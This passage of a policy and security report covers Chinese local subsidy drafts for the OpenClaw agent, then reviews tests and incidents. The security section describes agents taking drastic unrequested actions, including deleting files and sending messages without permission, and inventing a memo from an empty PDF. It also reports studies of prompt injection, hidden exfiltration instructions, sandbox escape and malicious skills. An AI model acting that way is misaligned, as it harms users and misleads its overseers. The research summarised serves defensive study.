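| Data | Free anonymised public data on transport, healthcare, city management and low-altitude flight; half the cost of data services for OpenClaw work; 30 per cent off a "lobster box", a ready-to-use storage device for running the agent | None given |
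| Buying agents | Up to 40 per cent of what a company spends on buying or building OpenClaw systems | 2 million yuan a year |
| Model projects | 30 per cent of spending on selected projects in manufacturing, government, business parks and healthcare | 1 million yuan, once |
| AI-made content | 30 per cent of fees for leading Chinese models that handle images and video as well as text | 1 million yuan a year |
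| Computing and demonstrations | Three months' free computing for companies new to an approved OPC community; up to half the cost of selected demonstration projects | 4 million yuan per project |
| People and premises | Payments to graduates who settle in Longgang; two months' free housing; up to 18 months of cheaper office space; money for those who run OPC communities | 100,000 yuan per graduate; 4 million yuan a year per operator |
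| Finance | Equity investment in promising new companies | 10 million yuan |
| Exports | Help with foreign markets, shipping and legal compliance; part of the premium for export credit insurance | None given |
| Prizes | Awards at hackathons and other contests | 500,000 yuan per team; 100,000 yuan per person |

An OPC community is a shared workspace or programme that gives solo founders desks, computing and contacts.

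Under the draft, the 10 million yuan would be an equity investment, although some reports described it as a grant. A public fund would buy part of the company, so the founder would own less of it and the district could profit if the company did well.

Longgang proposed rewarding "smart government" projects that use OpenClaw in government offices, like the civil servants' agent in neighbouring Futian, only days before the notices became public. None of Longgang's ten points requires a security check on OpenClaw.

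### Wuxi's twelve measures

The Wuxi zone paid more attention to security. Its draft has a longer title, which translates as "measures to support the integrated development of OpenClaw and other open-source community projects with OPC communities". Xinhua's *多地宣布下场“养龙虾”* (2026) ("many places announce they are joining in raising lobsters"), a Chinese round-up of the local drafts, sets out the money:

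- Cloud platforms that install OpenClaw free and supply development tools could recover the full cost, up to 1 million yuan.
- Developers could claim up to 300,000 yuan a year for research on the zone's own computing platform.
- Data labelling would earn up to 500,000 yuan, and data purchases up to 100,000.
- A specialised model for inspecting products or predicting machine faults would earn 500,000 yuan once it passed national registration.
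- Breakthroughs in key technologies, such as robots or automated inspection built with OpenClaw or similar tools, would earn up to 5 million yuan.
- Manufacturers that led a joint open-source laboratory or set open-source standards could receive up to 1 million yuan.
- Companies whose projects the zone chose as demonstrations would get back 20 per cent of what they spent on the technology, up to 2 million yuan.
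- Start-ups could have an office rent-free for up to three years. Fast-growing companies could have up to five years of rent subsidies, on at most 3,000 square metres a year.
- Outstanding contributors to the OpenClaw community who came to the zone to start a business for the first time could receive a living allowance of up to 120,000 yuan.

The 5 million yuan (about 726,000 dollars) in the headlines is the maximum support for difficult engineering work. *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project* (Cang, 2026) also links the amount to robots and inspection. A person who only installed the agent and opened a shop would not qualify for it.

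The draft's compliance measures apply mainly to cloud companies. Platforms that offered OpenClaw would have to give it only the access each task needs, block folders that hold sensitive data, and regularly run simulated attacks on the system. Two days later, the NVDB published similar but non-binding advice on permissions. The zone also planned an "AI compliance service centre" to help companies with data transfers abroad and intellectual property.

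Every installation would also need a certificate of compatibility with Chinese technology, which the zone described as a way to reduce supply-chain risk. Compatibility might protect a company if an American supplier cut it off, but it would do little against prompt injection, which works regardless of where the chip was made.

### What other places offered

The local drafts are hard to rank by their largest number, because each government attached that number to something different.

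| Place | Largest sums | Conditions and other support |
|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 10 million yuan | Equity investment in new companies; the largest subsidy for a project is 4 million |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | 5 million yuan | Breakthroughs in key technologies |
| Longhua, Shenzhen | 20 million yuan | Key projects in the agent industry |
| Hefei high-tech zone | 10 million yuan | Funding for OPCs and open-source AI projects, under a 15-point plan |
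| Changshu | 6 million yuan | OPC projects that win a place in an official talent programme; 3 million for platforms that install OpenClaw free and train users |
| Qixia, Nanjing | No ceiling reported | Free installation and computing; help with fees for leading Chinese models |

Longhua's figure comes from Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). The details on Qixia come from GMT8 Press' *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy* (2026), which reports that Jiangning, another Nanjing district, also issued a policy.

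Changshu, a textile city near Suzhou, had perhaps the most thorough draft. Manufacturing projects could recover 30 per cent of their cost, up to 1 million yuan. New founders could get 30 days of free office space, lodging and meals, and money towards the train to Shanghai. The city also planned to support companies that check skills for security before developers publish them. These checks would deal with malicious skills, a problem Longgang's draft did not address.

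In Qianhai, a business zone in Shenzhen, 前海管理局's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施* ("supporting measures for Qianhai OPC communities") gives founders access to the international internet, which is hard to buy in China, for foreign research papers, development resources and statistics. Founders also get up to three months' free use of a platform that installs OpenClaw and connects it to mainstream models.

### What a one-founder company in Wuxi could claim

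Suppose a software developer moves to the Wuxi zone and builds an OpenClaw tool that looks for cracks in photographs of machine parts. She rents a small office that would normally cost 2,000 yuan a month. During the year she spends 20,000 yuan on the zone's computing platform, 30,000 on labelling photographs and 10,000 on data. If the zone had adopted its draft and refunded all of this, her claim would look like this:

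| Item | Her claim for the year | Ceiling in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 24,000 yuan | Rent-free for up to three years |
| Computing | 20,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan a year |
| Data labelling | 30,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |
| Data purchases | 10,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |
| Living allowance | 120,000 yuan | 120,000 yuan |
| Total | 204,000 yuan (about 30,000 dollars) | |

More than half of this is the living allowance, which she might not get. Cang describes the allowance as open to first-time entrepreneurs in the zone's OpenClaw community, but the Chinese wording limits it to people who have made an outstanding contribution to the open-source community, which probably means writing code that other developers use. Without the allowance, she gets 84,000 yuan, all of it to cover her costs.

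The four cash ceilings add up to just over 1 million yuan. To reach them, our developer would first have to spend 900,000 yuan on computing and data, which hardly any solo founder could do. Xinhua's *One-person companies gain ground as AI reshapes entrepreneurship in China* (2026) cites a report that only one in five solo founders spends more than 200 dollars a month on computing. Our developer, at 20,000 yuan a year, is already in that top fifth. The subsidy covers the zone's own platform, so if her agent runs on a model rented from Alibaba or Tencent, those fees may not count.

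ChainCatcher's *Wuxi High-tech Zone in Jiangsu Province released 12 guidelines for "breeding crayfish"* (2026) describes the computing funding as support for OPC projects, while Xinhua's round-up describes it as open to any organisation that uses the platform. She qualifies for the funding under either description.

The measure for buyers might help her most. If a local factory bought her tool for 300,000 yuan and the zone picked the project as a demonstration, the factory would get 60,000 yuan back. A new company with no reputation could use that discount to win its first customer.

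### Whether one-person companies create jobs

Xinhua provides the best examples of the OPC argument. Zhang Qianchao sells baseball caps abroad from Hangzhou with 80 AI agents, which follow fashions on social media, design caps and answer customers. He had no export experience, but he set up the business in two months and can now produce more than 2,000 designs a month. Yao Zhenguo, a data analyst in Shanghai, does the accounts for more than 100 small companies. His AI system finishes in 15 minutes work that takes a traditional finance team five hours.

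Xinhua, a state news agency, chose these founders because they had done well, so they are weak evidence about the average founder. It also doesn't name the agents they use.

The two cases are mixed evidence about jobs. Zhang had planned to hire a team but decided he didn't need one, and Yao's customers may need fewer bookkeepers. An OPC gives its founder a job, which matters a lot to someone who has just graduated or left a large company, but the founder may be doing work that several employees would otherwise have done. Total employment rises only if such companies sell things that nobody would have sold without them. Zhang's caps may be an example, since he might never have started if he had needed to pay a team.

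Many founders find getting customers harder than handling the technology. Gao Ming left a big internet company after 16 years to start a business in Chongqing, but his friends and contacts didn't bring in enough work. His OPC community persuaded four large companies to break their projects into small pieces, and he won four of these for about 300,000 yuan. His experience is a good argument for the communities, but it has little to do with which agent the founders use.

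It also partly answers the complaint about lost state contracts. The notices, as described so far, do not stop a state-owned enterprise from buying a video or an analysis that a founder made with OpenClaw at home. The enterprise would have to be careful about what data it sent the founder, whose computer may be less secure than its own.

In a Hangzhou community's survey of more than 1,500 entrepreneurs, published in April, 52.4 per cent were still testing whether anyone wanted their product. Some rules also don't suit one-person companies. One founder told Xinhua that the local telecoms regulator wanted proof of social insurance for three responsible people before it would license his internet service, so he would have had to hire at least two people.

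The number of OPC communities grew from about 90 in March to more than 800 by the end of August, according to Xinhua. Xinhua's *China's "city of the future" builds hub for AI-powered one-person companies* (2026) reports that a team led by Yao Jianhua of Fudan University counted 426 in May, across 28 provincial-level regions. People's Daily Online's *Hangzhou sees rise of AI-driven one-person companies* (2026) reports 618 by the end of June, but in only 24 provinces, so the two counts must use different definitions of either a community or a province. A local government can also designate a floor of empty offices as a community, so the growth is better evidence of official enthusiasm than of successful companies.

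### Factories, Chinese models and a lead in the industry

There is much less evidence that OpenClaw makes factories more productive. Longgang's results come mainly from robots. The district sent robot companies into 40 local factories, listed 65 possible uses, and had paid out more than 10 million yuan in robot vouchers by September. Even the favorable article *广东省委深改委点名支持深圳龙岗* (2026), in Southern Metropolis Daily (南方都市报), reports that small manufacturers face high costs and that questions about data security and legal responsibility remain open.

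OpenClaw could still be useful in a factory's office, for instance to read fault reports and draft a repair schedule. The promoters' case weakens as its tasks get closer to controlling the machines, because MIIT's industrial security institute advised companies to avoid letting it run commands at all.

The argument about Chinese models and computing is stronger because it holds even if most one-person companies fail. Longgang's subsidy for AI-made content covers only Chinese models, as does Qixia's help with model fees. Wuxi's funding for computing goes back to the zone's own platform. A district that has paid for a computing centre needs customers for it, and agents use a lot of computing. The weakness is that usage subsidies pay as much for pointless tasks as for valuable ones.

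By 2028, Longgang aims to have more than 90 per cent adoption of agents and smart devices, which is the national target for 2030, and an AI industry worth over 100 billion yuan. 南方都市报's *龙岗建设省级AI实验区，两年后将落地千个智能应用标杆场景* (2026) reports these goals from the October launch of a provincial AI trial zone in the district.

OpenClaw gives a district little lasting advantage, because anyone can copy it and a solo founder can easily move to another city that offers free office space. But Longgang also has about 30,000 industrial companies that can make and test hardware, which other districts would find hard to match.

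### What companies gain

Companies had their own reasons to support adoption, most obviously token revenue. On 4 September Longgang offered local companies an AI assistant and up to 1 billion free tokens each for three months. Huang Wei, chief data officer of the district's data company, valued the tokens at about 10,000 yuan, according to 南方都市报's *又一龙搭子投入使用，龙岗将AI全面嵌入企业服务体系* (2026).

That price is 10 yuan per million tokens. A request that takes six calls to the model, each containing 50,000 tokens of instructions, files and earlier conversation, would use 300,000 tokens and cost 3 yuan. The free allowance works much like a trial. It would cover about 50 such requests every working day for the three months, after which the company would have to pay around 150 yuan a day to carry on.

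Longgang also set aside only 100 billion tokens in total, at a cost of about 1 million yuan. That would run out if 100 companies used their full allowance, though most would probably use far less.

Businesses pay for control over agents as well as for tokens. On 2 April, Tencent's cloud unit released ClawPro, a version of OpenClaw for companies. It has limits on token use and four layers of security, and prices start at around 100 yuan, according to the technology site DoNews. Baidu had launched a rival on 22 March called DuMate, which has a sandbox and controls on what the agent may do. Both came out after the notices became public, and the official warnings that pushed users towards Chinese versions probably helped their sales. The photo-app company Meitu makes money from agents in another way, by charging users each time an agent calls one of its image skills.

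A decision by the American company Anthropic probably helped Chinese model companies too. From 4 April, Claude subscriptions no longer covered OpenClaw use, so users who had run the agent on a flat monthly fee had a reason to look for cheaper tokens.

Some of the proposed subsidies would have paid companies for things they already wanted to do. Tencent installed OpenClaw for free in Shenzhen before Wuxi offered cloud platforms up to 1 million yuan for the same service and Changshu offered 3 million. Public money makes more sense for work from which no company expects a quick profit, such as checking the security of OpenClaw skills written by others.

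### The DeepSeek rush and other criticism

One official told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that measures like these follow the trend. A recent precedent was DeepSeek's R1 model, released free in January 2025. Within weeks, local governments, hospitals and state-owned enterprises were announcing that they had installed it. Longgang put R1 on its government network that February, and Futian introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's technology. Many organisations bought servers with the model preinstalled. The rush faded later in the year, as other Chinese models caught up and some buyers found little use for what they had bought.

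The speed of the OpenClaw drafts supports the official's view. Several cities published long lists of subsidies within about five days of one another. Changshu's draft repeats some of Longgang's measures almost word for word, including the "exclusive data services" for OpenClaw.

Promoters can reasonably reply that a passing fashion can still leave something useful behind. An office that installed DeepSeek in 2025 could later put a better model on the same servers. Desks, computing and business contacts remain useful to a founder who replaces OpenClaw with another agent. A Longgang official said in September that AI had become like water, electricity and gas. The promoters' argument is much stronger for general support than for "lobster boxes" or vouchers that only OpenClaw users could claim.

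Other critics were more concerned about the companies than the software. *增量政策力挺人工智能一人公司* (2026), in the newspaper 证券日报 (Securities Daily), lists unclear legal responsibility, businesses that cope badly with setbacks, and too many founders selling the same thing. If Zhang falls ill, nobody else can correct a mistake by one of his 80 agents. Lan Rixu, an economist at the Central University of Finance and Economics, told the newspaper that regulators should leave room for experiment but set firm limits, and that founders needed to take risk more seriously.

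### What became of the drafts

By December 2026 supporting one-person companies (OPCs) had become national policy, while OpenClaw had largely dropped out of the local schemes. Guangdong province issued an 18-measure plan for AI OPCs on 16 March, according to *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026), a notice on a regional government site. On 18 June MIIT and six other central bodies called for OPCs to be developed faster, and in October the government proposed new kinds of AI employment and entrepreneurship.

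It is unclear whether the Wuxi zone ever adopted its twelve measures or paid anyone under them. The same is true of Hefei, Changshu and the Nanjing districts.

Longgang's ten points may never have taken effect under their original name, but parts of them reappeared in a later offer. In June the district advertised a free seven-day course for 40 would-be founders. Those who then set up in Longgang would get two months' free housing, as in the March draft, and vouchers worth 5,000 yuan for making hardware prototypes. The course taught them to build agents on Coze, a platform owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, according to 罗 (2026), in *龙岗启动免费OPC创业培训 有意者可登录“技能广东”官网报名*.

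Larger sums were available under Longgang's general AI measures, which the district revised in 2026. The revised text would refund up to half of a company's computing costs, to a maximum of 20 million yuan, whichever agent it uses. In August Longgang invited applications under these measures for robot projects. 龙岗区政府's *2026年深圳市龙岗区场景应用揭榜项目扶持申报指南* (2026), the guide for applicants, offers up to 2 million yuan to a company that provides a real workplace for a robot and up to 3 million to the company that supplies the robot. The guide does not mention OpenClaw, but a guide to robot subsidies had no particular need to, so this doesn't prove that Longgang dropped the draft.

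Some local governments kept promoting OpenClaw by name after the notices. On 29 April, seven weeks after Bloomberg's report, a contest for one-person companies opened in Lin-gang, a development zone in Shanghai. Every entrant was to receive an OpenClaw agent as a partner, according to the Lin-gang government's *Lin-gang launches global OPC AI challenge*.

By autumn the offers were more ordinary. Wang Kai (2026) reports in *China's One-Person Economy* that a community for one-person companies (OPCs) in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, attracted founders with cheap computing and three years' free rent. In Longhua, whose March draft had promised up to 20 million yuan for key projects, a neighbourhood opened an OPC service centre on 9 November, following Shenzhen's citywide plan for OPCs. 王 and 洪 (2026), in *大岭社区OPC服务中心揭牌*, say the centre offers shared desks and help with company registration, tax and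 finding orders. Their article does not mention "lobsters", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw agents.

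## How dangerous OpenClaw has proved in tests and in use

In tests, researchers have repeatedly got OpenClaw to carry out harmful instructions, and criminals have published hundreds of fake skills to steal from its users. There is much less evidence of damage in workplaces. The official Chinese warnings do not name a state body or bank that lost data through the agent. Neither does the list of incidents in a March 2026 report by the Chinese security company Sangfor, which Xiamen University Tan Kah Kee College posted on its website. The argument for a ban therefore depends on potential harm, which controlled tests are the best way to assess.

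### The 57 per cent figure

The figure of 57 per cent for OpenClaw's robustness to prompt injection comes from a small test in February 2026. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, ran 34 cases on an ordinary installation without a sandbox. They used only one language model, MiniMax M2.1. An automatic judge and human reviewers read the full record of each run, and they agreed on all 34. The agent behaved safely in about 59 per cent of cases, but the results varied widely by type:

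| Type of case | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| Factual reliability on clear tasks | 100% |
| Routine operations | 75% |
| Honesty about what it had done | 71% |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | 57% |
| Open-ended goals | 50% |
| Vague instructions | 0% |

The paper gives percentages for these groups but not the number of cases in each. With 34 cases in total, 57 per cent almost certainly means four out of seven, and one more failure would have cut it to 43 per cent. The group also included both jailbreaks typed by the user and instructions hidden in material the agent reads, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often a hostile email would succeed.

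The result for vague instructions is at least as worrying for an office, although it probably comes from only six cases. In every case, the agent guessed what the user meant and took drastic steps, such as deleting files widely or overwriting settings, when it should have asked. In one, a user in a hurry asked it to clear large files out of a folder of exported account data, where a large file might be the only backup. The agent also wrote a policy memo "based on the document" when it received an empty PDF. An instruction in its memory to put honesty before finishing the task made this much less common.

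Hu and colleagues also explain why even a low failure rate may be too high. If 5 per cent of tasks go wrong and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 tasks is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The 5 per cent is only an example, but a busy clerk could easily give an agent 50 tasks in a week.

### How much depends on the model

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw against 47 attack scenarios with each of six models. They then added a layer that checks each tool call against a list of risky patterns and asks a person to approve dangerous calls.

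| Model | Attacks blocked by default | Attacks blocked with the approval layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% |

The choice of model mattered far more than the approval layer, which stopped only one extra attack with Gemini and one with DeepSeek. The layer missed attacks that used coded text or spread the harm over several innocent-looking steps, so nobody was asked to approve those commands. Claude did best, though four of the 47 attacks still got through. It was the hardest of these models for a Chinese bank to use legally, while Alibaba's Qwen, which came second in the tests, was easy to get.

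One scenario closely resembles the loan clerk's morning email. The agent had to summarise a file containing a hidden instruction to send secrets to an outside server. Claude and Qwen refused with and without the extra layer, while Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek followed the instruction both times. GPT's behaviour varied. One scenario isn't enough to rank the models, but it's striking that such a simple trick worked both times on half of them.

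The paper also reports that OpenClaw blocked only 17 per cent of attempts to escape its sandbox, a folder where the agent was supposed to stay. That figure overstates the danger, because OpenClaw can open files outside the folder by default and the test mostly measured this documented setting. One of the three scenarios only asked for a system log stored elsewhere on the computer. The paper's averages for other types of attack are unreliable because its text and table disagree.

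### A larger test, with Chinese versions

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five Chinese versions with 205 test cases. The researchers work at Xidian University and China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Product | All attacks | Stealing passwords and keys | Sending data out |
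|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |
| MaxClaw (MiniMax) | 16.0% | 7.1% | 0% |
| ArkClaw (Volcano Engine) | 29.6% | 21.4% | 13.3% |
| KimiClaw (Moonshot) | 40.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AutoClaw (Zhipu) | 49.5% | 57.1% | 13.3% |
| QClaw (Tencent) | 54.9% | 85.7% | 80.0% |

OpenClaw did better overall than four of the five Chinese versions, but the products ran on different models. In that comparison, OpenClaw used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw used Zhipu's GLM-4.6V. The fairest comparison is between OpenClaw and KimiClaw, because the researchers also ran OpenClaw on KimiClaw's model, Kimi K2.5. KimiClaw was much more likely than OpenClaw to help an attacker reach other machines on the network (67 per cent against 8), but less likely to give up passwords and keys (14 per cent against 29) or to send data out (0 per cent against 20).

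A "successful attack" in this test was not always harmful. Many cases asked the agent to look around the computer or network, for example by listing open connections, and these succeeded more than 65 per cent of the time on average. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an IT department might ask for the same thing when fixing a fault. Most of the cases also seem to have given the agent direct orders. The overall rates are therefore better evidence of what a dishonest employee or someone who had taken over the gateway could do with the agent than of the danger from a stranger's email.

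By April, *ClawGuard* (2026), which tested a protective layer for tool-using agents in general, had found that attacks using instructions hidden in web pages and local files already mostly failed against models with strong safety training. Attacks through skills still worked well unless something checked the agent's tool calls. With the layer on, no attacks succeeded against the stronger models in four of six benchmark settings. A bank that allowed OpenClaw would therefore have had good reason to block outside skills first.

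None of these tests can estimate how often someone will attack a bank, because the researchers chose the attacks themselves.

### Published flaws

The best-known flaw in OpenClaw's own code is listed as CVE-2026-25253 in a public catalogue of software flaws, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. OpenClaw's control page, which the owner opens in a browser, accepted a gateway address from a web link without checking it and sent the login token there. A malicious website could use this to get the token and then give the agent orders. Keeping the gateway off the public internet did not prevent the attack, because the owner's browser made the connection.

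The developers released a fix on 29 January 2026, five days before the flaw became public, according to Sangfor. By the time of the March notices, anyone who had kept OpenClaw up to date was protected from the flaw.

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM (2026) call this a passing bug but see a more lasting danger in OpenClaw's access to its own code and settings. A hidden instruction could in theory make OpenClaw use that access to switch off its own protections. The researchers based their assessment on the code as it stood in February.

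They had also tested two commercial agents in 2025, both from companies with stricter reviews than an open-source project, and ran their own commands on the servers behind both. This weakens the case for singling out OpenClaw, but it doesn't make OpenClaw safer.

Counts of OpenClaw's flaws vary so much that a single number means little:

- Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, found more than 100 security advisories and more than ten CVEs in public trackers by April.
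- Sangfor gives at least 110 disclosed flaws by the end of February, but elsewhere in the same report it counts just over 80 CVEs by early March.
- The Chinese police counted 258 in March.
- Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, analysed 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April.
- A security audit that Kaspersky publicised in January found 512, of which it rated eight critical.

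An advisory is a notice about a flaw, and not every advisory gets a CVE number. An audit can also list weaknesses that nobody could exploit in practice. A high count is partly due to the many researchers that such a popular program attracts. The developers had fixed more than 40 flaws by 26 February.

Suwansathit and colleagues attributed 121 advisories to the gateway, including seven critical and 47 high-severity ones, and 119 to the connections to messaging apps. They also showed that an attacker could take control of the computer by combining three flaws, none of them rated critical.

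Only 11 of the 470 advisories, or 2.3 per cent, concerned the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. This is probably partly because the developers set aside reports that show only prompt injection. A bank that relied on the advisories to judge the agent would therefore overlook prompt injection, the main reason to keep it away from customer files.

### Exposed instances

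An exposed instance is an OpenClaw installation that anyone can reach from the public internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found that the number of exposed instances rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, counted more than 30,000 for the security company Bitsight between 27 January and 8 February.

SecurityScorecard then reported on 9 February that more than 135,000 OpenClaw instances in 82 countries were exposed to the internet. This was probably a running total, since the news story *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* gives the number "as of this writing". Sangfor says the same company found only 40,214 in early March. The number is unlikely to have fallen by 70 per cent just as Chinese users were queuing for installations, so either the two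 scans counted different things or Sangfor got their order wrong.

The figure of more than 340,000 worldwide comes from Shanghai Jianqiao University, which credits "public security monitoring data" without naming the source. The source may be the OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard, a public list of installations. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* reports 250,586 entries on the list, and fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* reports 605,904. Neither count is dated, but 340,000 falls between them.

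Estimates of China's share vary widely by source. The table adds figures from GeoDataViewer's undated *OpenClaw Exposure Map* to those from SecurityScorecard and the Chinese police.

| Count | China | United States | Worldwide | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecurityScorecard, mid-March | 85,000 | 48,900 | Not given | Unknown |
| Chinese police, March | about 23,000 | Not given | over 200,000 | about 11% |
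| GeoDataViewer, undated | 40,886 | 16,860 | Not given | Unknown |
| Watchboard, undated | 345,097 | 151,562 | 605,904 | 57% |

Three of these four counts put China well ahead of the United States, and the police gave no American figure for the fourth. The watchboard's 57 per cent is the only published share consistent with that lead, but it comes from a brief summary of a list whose methods are unclear.

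These numbers are weak evidence about banks and ministries. On GeoDataViewer's map, the largest hosts include Baidu, with 21,380 instances under two entries, and Tencent, with 11,473. Many of these are probably rented cloud servers. A computer in a bank branch normally sits behind a firewall that blocks connections from outside, so a scan would usually miss it.

An exposed instance also may not have been compromised. A scan sends a request to an internet address and records whether the reply looks like OpenClaw. The gateway that replied may still require a password and have every current fix. Fewer than one in ten of the 135,000 instances that SecurityScorecard found (12,812) had a flaw that would let an attacker take control, and the scan did not show whether anyone had broken into those. The watchboard records whether each instance has a login, is active and has leaked credentials, and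 its entries include instances run by both careful and careless owners.

An instance that no scanner can reach isn't necessarily safe either. *LivePI* (2026) tested prompt injection on OpenClaw version 2026.3.24, using a server whose firewall refused incoming connections by default. The agent could still read email, web pages and group chats, any of which can carry a hidden instruction.

There is some evidence that people searched for exposed OpenClaw instances. Bruneau (2026), in *Scanning for AI Models*, reported that a sensor for recording unwanted connections began receiving probes for OpenClaw and other AI tools on 10 March. But all the probes in the shared database seemed to come from one address, so they are weak evidence of widespread attacks.

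### Malicious skills

Malicious skills are the clearest evidence that criminals targeted OpenClaw users, since somebody had to write and publish them. Sangfor collected the results of several audits of ClawHub:

| Auditor | Skills checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, early February | 2,857 | 341 malicious (12%) |
| Koi Security, early March | 10,700 | More than 820 malicious (about 8%) |
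| Snyk, February | 3,984 | 1,467 with security defects (37%); 76 confirmed malicious |
| Tork Network | 500 | 30% with serious problems; 10% actively dangerous |
| Bitdefender | Not given | About 900 malicious (about 20%) |

Koi's first result is close to the police count of 336 out of 3,016. Li and colleagues report that the total reached 1,184 as the investigation widened.

Snyk's figure of 37 per cent is the easiest to misuse, because it includes skills with careless mistakes, such as a key left in the code. Snyk confirmed malicious content in only about 2 per cent. Sangfor wrongly says that the 820 malicious skills were about 20 per cent of the registry, when its own table gives 8 per cent.

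The share of malicious skills also doesn't measure how likely a user is to install one, and none of these audits counted victims. A few criminals can change the share a great deal, even if hardly anyone downloads their work. A single account published 677 malicious packages, and 335 of the 341 in Koi's first audit belonged to one campaign, known as ClawHavoc.

The campaign's disguises suggest that it mainly targeted individuals. Of the fake skills, 111 posed as tools for cryptocurrency wallets, 57 as tools for YouTube, and only 17 as connections to Google's office software. Bank employees would have had little use for most of them at work, but the malware collected saved passwords and keys, and it would have taken a bank's too.

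OpenClaw now uses VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check new skills. This should catch known malware, but it can't remove malicious skills that users have already installed.

### What users report

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines problems that users and developers reported. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts published on 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. The researchers also kept 180 of 358 security issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page.

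These 342 reports covered 521 weaknesses. Just over a third were access problems, such as open gateways and agents with too many permissions. Leaks of sensitive information made up 18 per cent and injection 17 per cent, a category that includes ordinary input errors as well as prompt injection.

One user wrote that the agent had sent messages from their Discord and Instagram accounts without permission. Another reported that their agent got stuck overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Other posts shared news about exposed gateways or warned about what a malicious email could do. Akhond and colleagues treat all these posts as reports of concerns, not confirmed attacks.

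The 162 posts are fewer than 1 per cent of the total, but that share doesn't measure how often accidents happen. Users may never find out that their agent leaked a file, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than about an uneventful week. Reddit is also blocked in China, so the study shows little about Chinese users.

### Confirmed incidents

Sangfor's report lists three confirmed cases from the first months of 2026:

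- In late January the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw instances without a login. He got into several of them and could read keys and months of private chats, send messages as the owner and run commands with full control of the machine.
- In February the security company Wiz found an open database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It exposed about 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,000 private messages.
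- On 25 February the company Hudson Rock reported that ordinary password-stealing malware had copied one user's OpenClaw folder, including the keys to every connected service.

These cases confirm that open gateways and stored keys are dangerous. But O'Reilly was a researcher, Moltbook was a separate website, and the malware copied the OpenClaw folder along with many other files. None of the three involved a criminal hijacking an agent with a hidden instruction, which is the main concern in the security case.

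Sangfor also says that staff had installed OpenClaw without permission at 22 per cent of monitored companies, though it doesn't say who monitored the companies or which countries they were in.

Documented losses in China are even harder to find. The OECD's *Widespread Security Incidents and Risks from OpenClaw AI Agent in China*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, begins by saying that the agent caused data leaks, takeovers and fraud, but its explanation further down says that no specific harm has yet been reported. CNCERT's March alert gave no example, and Chinese users' complaints about deleted email and leaks name no victims or amounts.

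None of these sources reports a breach of a Chinese state body or bank through OpenClaw. This is only weak evidence that no large breach had occurred, because a Chinese ministry would be unlikely to announce a leak and a bank might mistake one for normal email. Some governments are more open. WASOC, the Western Australian government's cyber security centre, said in *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) that it had received no reports of attackers using the flaws on the state's networks.

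### Whether this was enough to justify a ban

A bank can restrict a program before a theft occurs, but it should have some idea of the odds. Suppose an attacker emails the same hidden instruction to 1,000 bank clerks who let OpenClaw read their mail. If the agents resist it 99 per cent of the time, about ten will still follow it, and each of those can open its clerk's loan files. Most of the models that Shan and colleagues tested resisted far less than 99 per cent of attacks, although those attacks were more varied than a single email.

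On this evidence, it was reasonable to ban OpenClaw from computers that hold customer records or government files, even without a known breach. Most of the measured dangers involve the theft of files or keys, or access to other computers, so they are a weak reason to ban it from an isolated spare machine.

The evidence is also getting old. All of these controlled tests predate OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, and newer language models have appeared since. The Reddit posts end in July. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, says the release contains about half of all the code contributions the project has ever accepted, so the flaws listed in the spring were found in a rather different program.

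Some of the old test results probably still apply to the new version. TechSpot reports that the sandbox is still off by default, so a test of an agent without one remains relevant to anyone who keeps the standard settings. But the new version blocks network installations that would be exposed without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, which should reduce the number of open gateways. A bank reviewing its ban now should repeat the tests on the current version, using the model its staff would run.

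## Whether Chinese versions and stricter settings remove the need for a ban

Instead of banning OpenClaw in March 2026, a bank that wanted the agent's benefits could switch to a Chinese version or keep OpenClaw and limit what it could do.

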